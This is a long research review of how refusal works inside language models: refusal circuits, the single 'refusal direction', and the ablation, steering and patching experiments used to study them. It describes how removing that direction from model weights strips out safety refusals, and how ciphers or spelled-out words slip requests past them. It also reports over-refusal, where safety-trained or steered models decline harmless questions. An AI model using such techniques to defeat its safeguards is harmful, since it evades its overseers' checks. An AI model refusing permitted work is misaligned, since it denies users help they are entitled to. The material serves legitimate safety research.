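# Content-agnostic mechanisms behind safety behaviors in language models, and how they can be exploited

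## What it means for a safety behavior to ignore content

Companies train chat models such as Claude, Llama and Qwen to refuse harmful requests, to obey some instructions over others, and to withhold words or facts on command. A model could produce these safety behaviors by working out what would happen if someone fulfilled the request. It could also use a general operation that runs the same way for every topic and is triggered by a stock phrase, or by a text's style or position in the prompt. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained models, have found parts of both kinds of mechanism. The difference matters for security because an adversary who can redirect the general operation may not have to change the content of the request.

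### From a request to the first word of a refusal

Before a model reads a request such as "How do I make a bomb?", software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and wraps it in a chat template, the fixed tokens that mark where system, user and assistant text begin and end. In the Qwen template that *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reproduces, each turn opens with a marker and the word "system" or "user", and closes with another marker. The last template tokens mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the reply follows them.

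The model turns every token into a vector, and each layer adds to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update for token t at layer l as

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

The attention term comes from attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to later ones in learned proportions. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that works on each position separately. Information flows only forward through the text, so the vectors for "How do I make a" are the same whether the next word is "bomb" or "cake". After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

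In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced this question through the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activity into features, learned units that a researcher can often match to a concept. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Combined with "make", these activate features for making a bomb and then features for dangerous weapon requests. The weapon-request features, together with features for a dialogue between a human and an assistant, activate a cluster for harmful requests and refusals. This cluster raises the probability of "I", the word that very often opens this model's refusals.

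Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, mapped where along the prompt this happens. They ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", copied activations from the first run into the second, one token and a few layers at a time, and noted which copies made the model refuse the cake question. At the word "bomb", copying had a strong effect from the early layers on. At the question mark right after it, copying did almost nothing in the early layers and had its strongest effect in the middle ones. The effect then faded over the following tokens and partly returned at the last token of the template. Forty prompt pairs covering a range of harms showed the same general pattern. So the refusal forms just after the harmful word, and its result still has to reach the end of the prompt.

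Refusals often open with a stock phrase. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to harmful test prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I". A chat model that answers immediately has to decide whether to refuse before that phrase begins. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought first, which gives them more time to decide. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled several chains per prompt and several answers per chain from four open models. Answers that shared a chain varied much less than answers that shared only the prompt, so the models make part of the decision during the reasoning.

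### What training teaches

*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that some models refuse a few harmful requests after pretraining alone, when they have only learned to predict the next token in text. Safety training makes refusal far more frequent. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. In preference training, they give it a better and a worse reply to the same prompt.

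*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) measured how such training affects both attack success and refusals of harmless prompts. Before training, harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised, succeeded against Gemma-2-9B 72.1% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning cut that to 31.0% and preference training cut it to zero, but refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 0.4% to 36.0% and 31.6%, respectively. Fine-tuning on written reasoning about why a request is or isn't harmful gave a better balance on this model, with 7.9% attack success and 0.8% over-refusal, though the same training left over-refusal at 42.8% on Llama-3.1-8B.

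A refusal without an explanation in the training data does not show which property of the request called for it. If every role-play prompt in the data is also harmful, "refuse role-play" fits the examples as well as "refuse harm", and Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, warn that models may learn to refuse role-play. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a cue that coincides with the right answer in training but not elsewhere. The survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, catalogs shortcuts in language models that rely on single words, position and writing style. Models can also use similar cues in place of knowing who is speaking in a conversation.

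### Content-agnostic mechanisms and content-specific judgments

A content-agnostic mechanism produces a safety behavior in the same way whatever the request is about. A content-specific judgment depends on the consequences of fulfilling the request. A reaction to the word "bomb" alone falls between the two, because it depends on the topic but not the consequences. People who want to detect a bomb also use the word.

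Most safety behaviors are partly content-sensitive and partly content-agnostic, so it helps to split them into three steps: recognizing a case, carrying the result to the point of decision, and acting on it. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, calls these steps detection, routing and output, and shows that models with similar detection can respond very differently. Frank asked four models politically sensitive questions in Chinese. In all four, a simple classifier could identify sensitive questions from the activations with 94 to 99% accuracy, even on topics absent from the classifier's training. Yet Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of its replies, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88%.

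Even the carrying step can mix attention to content with attention to form. In a follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank found a head in a middle layer of Qwen3-8B that focuses on the sensitive word, or on punctuation when the prompt is harmless. Switching that head off weakened the contributions of five of six later heads that push toward refusal. Those later heads attend mostly to formatting and position. Attacks can also affect different steps. *HARC* (2026) compared three known attacks and found that one lowered the refusal signal in the prompt but left the harmfulness signal intact, while another lowered both.

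A shared final step is not a flaw in itself if earlier steps distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to work somewhat like this. Lindsey and colleagues found that many features for particular harms feed into a smaller group of features for harmful requests in general. They suggest that the model learns the specific features in pretraining and that fine-tuning connects them to the general ones, but they leave open how far the features converge. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* identified a feature for infectious disease in Gemma-2-2b-it. Amplifying it triggers a refusal about disease, which is hard to reconcile with the view that content plays no part.

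Any weakness lies in what triggers the final step and who can influence that trigger. When Frank put requests into a simple letter cipher, the measured influence of the content-reading head fell by about 70% in Qwen3-8B, and that of its counterparts in two other models fell by about 99%. The models mostly tried to decode the puzzle instead of refusing. The final step was intact, but too little signal reached it to trigger a refusal. Frank could not determine whether the models had failed to understand the encoded request or had understood it too late in the computation.

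### Two tests

One way to test whether a safety behavior depends on content or form is to hold the content fixed and change its position, format or style. Chen and Lindsey give an example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "How do I detect a bomb?" with sensible safety advice. When "bomb" is spelled out in separate capital letters, the model refuses and talks about creating explosives, although the question doesn't ask about that. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spelling resembles jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse) in the training data, but they found no direct evidence of this.

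Wu and colleagues put a number on this kind of dependence. They place one request in several wrappers, such as role-play or translation, and compute for each version

s = (highest score of any refusal token) − (highest score of any answering token)

at the point where the reply begins. The variance of s across wrappers then measures how much the form matters. They use it as a training penalty, but it works equally well as a yardstick, provided that harmless requests go through the same wrappers. A model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect mark.

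A failure on this test needs careful interpretation, because changing the form of a request can also hide its content. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that conveys the word "bomb" only through the initials of other words. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the word out letter by letter without forming the combined concept internally, so nothing triggered a refusal until it had started answering. That points to a failure to recognize the content, which could happen even in a system that judges content very well once it has understood it.

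The other test is whether one intervention inside the model changes the behavior for unrelated content. If removing a single component stops refusals about weapons, fraud and malware alike, those refusals share that component. The best-known candidate is the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream along which refused and answered requests differ on average. The result can vary between models. Frank compared the direction for politically sensitive questions with the one for harmful requests and found them almost perpendicular in models from three laboratories (cosine similarity about 0.05), but nearly parallel in the early layers of a fourth laboratory's model (0.93). The test also needs controls, because an intervention that badly damages the model may stop refusals too, so Frank also removed sentiment, formality and random directions. A positive result shows that the refusals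 share a step, but not that the model recognizes harmful content crudely, since removing a shared step can stop refusals however accurate the recognition is.

### The tools and what they can prove

| Tool | What the researcher does | What a clear result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier to read a property, such as harmfulness, from activations | A correlation: the information is present, whether or not the model uses it |
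| Steering | Adds a chosen vector v to an activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength | A sufficient cause: the vector can bring the behavior about |
| Ablation | Removes a component, or subtracts the part of h that lies along a direction | A necessary cause: the behavior depends on what is gone |
| Patching | Copies activations from one run of the model into another | A sufficient cause if the copy brings the behavior about, a necessary one if it breaks it |
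| Attention knockout | Blocks attention from one group of tokens to another | A necessary route for the information |

Probe results are the easiest of these to over-interpret. Frank trained a probe on 48 prompts, each represented by 4,096 numbers, and it separated political from neutral questions perfectly. The same method also separated food from technology perfectly, and did just as well on randomly shuffled labels. Only testing on held-out topics distinguished the real concept from the shuffled labels.

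Wang and colleagues trained harmfulness probes that scored above 98% on data similar to their training data. They then replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On one benchmark, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified only 20.6% of these prompts correctly and labeled the rest malicious. Rewording the same harmless requests brought accuracy back to 96.0%, so the probe had learned the phrasing. The model itself may not rely on phrasing, since a probe learns whatever most easily separates its training examples. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a detection score of 0.99 out of 1 in Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention heads, even with harmful and harmless prompts matched for sentence structure and wording. Sentence form cannot explain that score, but the words for the harmful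 actions still might.

Interventions get closer to causes, but a component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with logic gates. Suppose that a refusal requires both a harm signal and a signal that a user is asking. Copying in the harm signal alone then doesn't produce a refusal, while removing either signal stops one. If either of two heads is enough, copying in one produces a refusal, and removing one has no effect. A small effect from intervening on a single component is therefore weak evidence that the component plays no role. Models do contain backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. Similar redundancy may explain a result of Frank's in Phi-4-mini, where 32 of 33 refusals remained after ablating one head and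 8 remained after ablating ten heads across several layers.

Patching also reveals only the effects of what differs between the two prompts. The bomb and cake pair can show how the model processes the harmful word, but not how it responds to a cue of position or style that both prompts share. To find such a cue, a researcher has to vary it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends looking for four results together: copying the activations in restores the behavior, removing them eliminates it, a simplified circuit put in their place still produces it, and all of this holds for examples not used in the search. Few studies of refusal meet all four criteria.

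### Who can reach the mechanism

Some adversaries can only send text. They may be the user, or someone who wrote a web page or email that the model reads while working for another person. They can reword a request, surround it with other material or change its format, but they can affect the model's internals only through the tokens. Hu and colleagues point out that text added after a harmful request cannot alter the activations the model has already computed for that request, because information flows only forward. The added text can only change how later positions use those activations.

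Others can edit activations or weights, because the developer has published the model or because they have stolen it. They can steer, ablate or retrain the model without any clever wording. Whoever writes the chat template falls in between, controlling the fixed tokens around every message but not the weights. This control can affect how often the model refuses. In tests by *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), a safety-oriented template combined with a safety-oriented system prompt raised refusals of malicious prompts by 12.5% on average.

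An attack result obtained with one kind of access to a model does not by itself show what is possible with another. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, records attack results together with the access and number of attempts they assume, and treats mechanistic accounts of safety training as hypotheses about particular models and interventions. An ablation that eliminates refusals shows what someone with the model's weights can do. If people can only send the model text, the same finding becomes a vulnerability once someone shows that some input causes a similar internal change.

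## The single refusal direction

The argument over whether refusals depend on content began largely with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied 13 open chat models and found in each a single direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

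The researchers first tried to trace refusal component by component. According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the blog post that previewed the paper, this gave them a rough outline of a circuit but little insight. They then turned to a simpler hypothesis, that many different harmful requests activate one intermediate feature, which makes the model refuse. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals on every topic, and injecting it should cause them on any topic.

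### Extracting the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions, such as requests for phishing scams and computer viruses, and on 128 harmless ones, such as a request for a Memorial Day speech. They recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction. For each token position i and layer l, they then computed a difference in means:

r(i, l) = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

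Averaging cancels much of what is specific to one prompt, such as its being about phishing, and keeps what separates the two groups. The length of the resulting vector measures how far apart the groups are.

Each combination of layer and position yields one candidate, so Llama-3 8B, with 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, has 160. To compare candidates quickly, the researchers computed the total probability P of the tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I" in "I cannot", and took the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). They used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts to find the candidate whose removal lowered this score the most. The candidate also had to cause refusals when added, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the word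 "I".

This search favors vectors that work, so success on the selection prompts proves little. The evidence comes from separate test prompts.

### Adding and removing it

To induce refusal, Arditi and colleagues added the vector to the activations at the layer it came from, at every token position: x' = x + r. To prevent refusal, they rescaled r to length 1 and projected it out of the activations at every layer and position:

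x' = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 2). The component of x along r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. Removing it gives

x' = (5, 2) − 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.24, −1.68)

The new vector has no component along r, since 0.6 × 2.24 − 0.8 × 1.68 = 0. Everything at right angles to r is unchanged. Addition instead shifts every activation by the same amount. If the original difference in means was (3, 4), which has length 5 and points the same way as r, adding it to x gives (8, 6) and raises the component along r from 4.6 to 9.6.

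The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The test set contained 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction cut the share of replies containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier rated safe from 97% to 15%. The two measures can disagree, as when an altered Gemma 7B answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe using baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt. The reply wasn't a refusal, but it posed little danger.

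Adding the refusal direction produced refusals of harmless requests, sometimes absurd ones. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous because poses put strain on the body. It also declined to list present continuous verbs, saying that this would be illegal and unethical. The replies mentioned the topic of each request, though neither topic gave a reason to refuse.

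Removing the direction did little other damage. Most models scored about the same as before on tests of knowledge and reasoning, although Qwen 7B and Yi 34B lost some accuracy, and all 13 did worse on a test of truthfulness that includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes. An altered Llama-3 8B could still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to say exactly that, so removing the direction had not simply blocked the words of a refusal.

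Anyone with a model's weights can edit them to remove the refusal direction permanently. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later counted about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names refer to an adaptation of the technique.

### Replications and exceptions

Later experiments mostly confirm that removing the refusal direction works, but the size of the effect varies. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) adds a control, in which removing a random direction changed nothing. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) extends the result to Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found a weaker effect. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found large differences between model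 families.

| Experiment | Refusals of harmful requests before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, four models | 92–99% | 2–6% |
| *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Ouro-1.4B | 95% | 13% |
| *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* | 68% | 20% |
| Reblitz-Richardson, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Reblitz-Richardson, OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% |
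| Reblitz-Richardson, Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% |

These figures come from different prompts and slightly different interventions, so small differences between rows mean little. The clearest failure, not shown in the table, was in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, where Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction whose removal worked. Removing one candidate turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and removing another turned none. Removing a third stopped 88% of refusals, but only by reducing the output to nonsense. Arditi and colleagues had warned that their result might not carry over to untested models.

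Their own paper contains another exception. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, they tested altered models with and without each family's default system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. With the prompt, attack success fell from 79.9% to 22.6% for Llama-2 7B and from 62.9% to 4.4% for the 70B version. The altered Qwen models showed no such drop.

Llama-2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant. This difference in wording doesn't seem to explain the models' different results, because attack success on the altered Qwen 7B was still 75.5% when the researchers gave it Llama-2's prompt. They also tried 12 different system prompts on each model. Attack success averaged 30.0% for Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points across prompts, while Qwen 7B averaged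 76.7% and varied much less. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 responds more strongly to system prompts in general.

In Llama-2, the direction is necessary for refusal without a system prompt, but much less so with one. The model may have a second way to refuse, in which it follows a written instruction to be safe and doesn't need the direction. Or the system prompt may change which direction controls refusal. The templates that Arditi and colleagues list contain no system prompt, so they seem to have extracted the direction without one, and their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The second way to refuse, if it exists, offers little protection against someone who has the weights, since they can leave out the system prompt.

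### The same signal at many depths

The chosen vector comes from one layer, but in an independent replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusal did not depend on that layer. Removing the direction found at layer 12 from all 32 layers gave 97% attack success. Computing a separate direction for each layer and removing it from that layer also gave 97%, and doing the same while leaving layer 12 unchanged gave 98%.

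The experiment can't show whether the model computes refusal once or many times. Anything layer 12 leaves in the residual stream is still there for the ablation at layer 13 to remove, so a single computation whose result persists through later layers would produce the same numbers.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found that removing the refusal direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusals. That close to the output, however, the ablation may only be suppressing the opening words of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding late layers from their search.

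Measuring which components write to the direction gives better evidence that many contribute. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the leading attention head supplied 11.7% of the measured attention contribution to the refusal signal, and that reaching 80% took 67 heads. The MLPs supplied 38% of the total signal. This spread across components may also help explain the weak result for Llama-3.1-8B in the table. Reblitz-Richardson's edit stopped only one layer from writing to the direction, while the replication removed the direction from every layer.

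*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) traces the connections between parts of the model that build the refusal signal. Out of 260,956 candidate connections, 699 were enough to reconstruct almost all of the component along the refusal direction at layer 15. Disabling a selected set of connections lowered the log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −9.7, while disabling random sets of the same size barely changed them. Restoring only the component along the refusal direction, a single number at each prompt token, reversed 94% of the drop. This is strong evidence that those connections affect refusal mainly through that component. The paper cautions that this result doesn't show that all refusal is one-dimensional, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for several directions.

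### The same signal in many languages

Translating a request changes its wording but keeps its content, so translation can test whether the refusal direction is specific to English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages. Removing the English direction sharply increased harmful answers in the other languages too. Gemma-2-9B already answered 57% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, and removal raised this to 87%. Removing directions extracted from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in most languages. The directions for different languages were nearly parallel.

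Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tried three languages with much less training data. Without any intervention, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answered 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. When a model already answers nearly everything, removal can't add much, so Ivanova measured the share of the remaining room that it used up:

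Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0% to 99.1%, a gain of only seven points but a Δ of about 0.89. The Belarusian direction also transferred well to English. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed compliance in English, which rose from 4.9% to 5.9%. Neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction had a clear effect in Bashkir or Tajik.

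Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with such weak refusal don't reliably control refusal in any language. This slightly overstates the case for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%. The directions probably transfer poorly because the model seldom refuses in these languages, so the average over harmful prompts contains little refusal to extract. Ivanova tested one model on machine translations, and translation quality was hardest to check for Bashkir.

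Models refuse less often in some languages, even though the direction seems to be shared. Wang and colleagues point out that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together outside English, which weakens the signal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found this explanation incomplete. Across three models and 23 languages, refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet a direction learned from ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher along this direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. But the scores of harmful prompts had shifted downward and often fell short of the range associated with refusal. Adding more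 of the direction restored many refusals, but not all.

These results show that the refusal signal is largely independent of language, at least where the model refuses reliably, but not that it is independent of content. Wang and colleagues used the same requests in every language, and we would expect even a model that understood each request perfectly to produce the same signal for a Thai request and its German translation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) offers some evidence of shared understanding across languages. In the multilingual model it examines, a probe identified the input language with 99.6% accuracy at the first layer but only 40% at layer 11, and the model detected harm in these more language-neutral middle layers.

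### What the direction leaves open

Removing the refusal direction stops refusals however well or badly the model recognizes harm, as removing any shared step would. This one component of the residual stream could receive input from hundreds of specialized computations for harms such as poisons, fraud and stalking, or from a crude reaction to alarming words. Arditi and colleagues showed that harm recognition has a common output, but they say in their blog post that they don't fully understand how the model computes the direction from harmful text.

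The name "refusal direction" is provisional. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" builds the vector by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, not by comparing refused prompts with answered ones of equal harmfulness. The vector could therefore represent "refuse", "harm" or "danger", as the paper acknowledges. The yoga reply fits either reading. Adding the vector may have triggered a refusal for which the model then invented a reason, or it may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous.

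Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions from four chat models and looked for them in the corresponding base models, which haven't had safety training. Harmful prompts, but not harmless ones, expressed the directions strongly there too. This suggests that the directions represent something like harm, which safety training later connects to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson's results for OLMo-3 suggest otherwise. A direction extracted from the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the one in the finished chat model, about twice the level expected by chance. Both findings may be right, because the tests use different models and token positions and compare different things. A base model could represent harm in roughly the same direction as the chat model without yet having the signal that appears at the end of the chat template.

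More direct evidence comes from testing what models can still do after the ablation. In a single example, Arditi and colleagues asked an ablated Llama-3 8B which of five requests it should reject. It picked the same three as the original model, including instructions for a Molotov cocktail, although its reasons made little sense. Reblitz-Richardson tested moral judgment on 48 scenarios before and after removing the direction. OLMo-3 stopped refusing but judged the scenarios as well as before. Its accuracy went from 75% to 79%, which is within the range that random directions produced. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while random directions of the same size left it at about 75%, so the refusal direction in that model seems to carry some of the content that moral judgments depend on.

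To find out what information the refusal signal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of closely matched requests that call for opposite moral verdicts and patched activations from one into the other. Some patches were confined to a small set of directions along which moral and neutral texts differ. In OLMo-3, these reproduced 66% of the full patch's effect on moral judgment but only 24% of its effect on refusal, no more than patching a single harm direction did. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar test gave 79% for judgment and 85% for refusal. The OLMo-3 figures come from 42 pairs, too few to settle that comparison statistically, but the results suggest that two models can both have a refusal direction that depends on different information, a narrow signal of harm in OLMo-3 and a much broader range of moral content in Llama-3.1-8B.

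## Whether different kinds of refusal share one mechanism

Chat models decline many requests that aren't dangerous, such as questions about a person who doesn't exist, a document the user forgot to include, or how the model spent its weekend. Arditi and colleagues extracted the refusal direction from harmful requests only, so their result doesn't show whether "I don't know who that is" comes from the same mechanism as "I can't help with that". If the mechanism is shared, refusal is a general operation that very different judgments can trigger; otherwise, disabling one kind of refusal may leave the others working.

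### Eleven sets of refusals

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 sets of prompts. Six concern safety and content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things a model can't do, such as transcribing audio or having a personal life. Two contain requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal that pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound similar.

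For each set, the researchers computed a difference in means between prompts the model should decline and harmless prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were close (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and the XSTest set were almost perpendicular (−0.06). Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same set had average similarities above 0.95. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain them either, since every set covers many subjects.

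The researchers then added each direction to the model's activations and tested the model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each set. At the main steering strength, Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. This agreement alone is little evidence of a shared mechanism, because any vector that makes a model refuse everything would produce similar rates, however it works.

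Results at lower strengths are more informative. The direction for help with crimes made the model refuse 98% of harmful prompts at the strength where it also refused 66% of harmless ones. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person needed twice the strength to reach 66% refusal of harmless prompts, and the model then refused 100% of harmful ones. So the trade-off between the two rates is nearly the same across directions, but some directions need less strength to reach a given point on it. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left both rates about where they started.

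Removing a direction from the model separates the kinds of refusal better. When the researchers removed a direction derived from safety prompts, Gemma stopped refusing requests for hate speech and help with crimes, but it still refused 34 to 45% of the prompts in the four non-safety sets. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B mostly refused at similar rates, though they refused only 11% and 15% of incomplete requests, respectively. Only Gemma's figures are a true before-and-after comparison, because the researchers chose test prompts that Gemma had refused.

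### Why different directions can have the same effect

A little arithmetic shows how directions can differ and still control one mechanism. Suppose that two refusal vectors share a component s, and that each also has a component of its own, with s, t₁ and t₂ all of length 1 and at right angles to one another:

v₁ = (s + t₁)/√2 and v₂ = (s + t₂)/√2

Their cosine similarity is 0.5. If refusal in the later layers depends only on s, adding either vector has the same effect on whether the model refuses. t₁ and t₂ can still affect something else, such as the wording of the refusal.

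Removal works differently. Take a prompt of the second kind, with activation x = s + t₂, and project out v₁:

x' = x − v₁(v₁·x) = ½s − ½t₁ + t₂

The removal leaves half of the shared signal in place, which may be enough to cause a refusal. The non-safety refusals that remained in Gemma could therefore come from a separate mechanism or from a shared one that the removal only weakened.

Even perpendicular vectors can affect the same behavior, because later layers may use both or turn one into the other. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a direction for a compliant persona that suppresses refusal. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, too far from −1 for the two simply to cancel out. Low similarity can also coincide with a weak effect. Ivanova's Bashkir direction was almost exactly perpendicular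 to the English one (about −0.01) and had little effect in English. But the Bashkir signal peaked at later layers than the one where Ivanova extracted it, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference between the two directions.

Further removal tests in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* are hard to interpret. In Gemma, removing any one of ten of the 11 directions stopped at most 4% of refusals across all the sets, which the researchers describe as poor transfer. But the direction from the main safety set stopped only 2.5% of refusals in the safety and content-policy sets, so it also failed on its own kind of refusal. It would be good evidence of a common component if a direction built from all 11 sets stopped most refusals. The researchers report that one did, stopping 70 to 87% in the three models, but the appendix shows that those figures come from the best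 of several recipes for each model, and the one for Qwen used only safety prompts. Simple mixtures of the 11 sets averaged between 27 and 46%.

### Shared features and features for style

To explain why the directions act alike, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few active features. For each set, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered harmless ones. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features ranked in the top 1,000 for all 11 sets, and the researchers call these a reusable core. Other features appeared in only a few sets, such as one for requests to draw portraits and one for requests for stock tips.

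The refusals probably share less than the overlap suggests, because most sets used the same pool of harmless prompts and the lists contained 1,000 features, far more than the ten per set needed in the steering experiments. Still, averaging those ten features gave a vector that raised both refusal and over-refusal, much as the original directions did.

The remaining features may account for differences in style. The researchers asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady while steering it with each of two directions. With the direction for questions that treat it as a person, Gemma replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. With the direction for inappropriate topics, it called the theft morally reprehensible and illegal. Across 25 harmful prompts, Gemma cited its limitations in every refusal under the first direction, and safety or ethics in every refusal under the second.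 The pattern was weaker in the other models. Llama and Qwen both cited safety most often under the first direction.

The researchers also rewrote the prompts behind some directions so that they kept the topic but invited a different kind of refusal. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had small effects and two had none. A direction can thus encode the reason for a refusal somewhat independently of the topic, but the evidence comes mostly from one rewrite in one model.

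### "I don't know" and "I won't"

Refusals from different datasets are hard to compare because the prompts differ in many ways besides the reason for refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 matched groups of four questions to reduce these differences. In one example, all four questions ask how to find a phone number. One asks for the number of a character in an invented novel, which the model can't know, and another for the number of a named neighbor, which it shouldn't give out. The two controls ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

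Son and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only groups in which all six models refused the first two questions and answered the controls. Subtracting the activations for each control from those for its matching refusal gave one direction for missing knowledge and one for safety. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79.

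They also split each direction into a part along the line midway between the two and a remainder at right angles to it. For unit vectors with cosine similarity c, these parts have lengths

shared = √((1 + c)/2) and specific = √((1 − c)/2)

With c = 0.75, the two lengths are about 0.94 and 0.35. Son and colleagues report lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 and 0.32 to 0.39, which follow from the cosine similarity and so aren't additional evidence.

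The alignment may also partly reflect something other than refusal. In the phone number example, both refused questions concern a named individual and both controls concern an institution, so both directions would still contain that difference after the controls are subtracted. A second set of 125 groups based on XSTest gave a similar alignment in one model (0.76), so the alignment is less likely to result from a quirk of the original questions.

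A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls classified the knowledge questions with 80 to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on the knowledge questions was only 58 to 63% accurate on the safety questions, where guessing would give 50%, even though the knowledge probes scored about 95% on their own kind of question. They may have learned to recognize invented names, which wouldn't help with questions about a real neighbor. Son and colleagues similarly conclude that the knowledge direction contains more information specific to its own kind of refusal.

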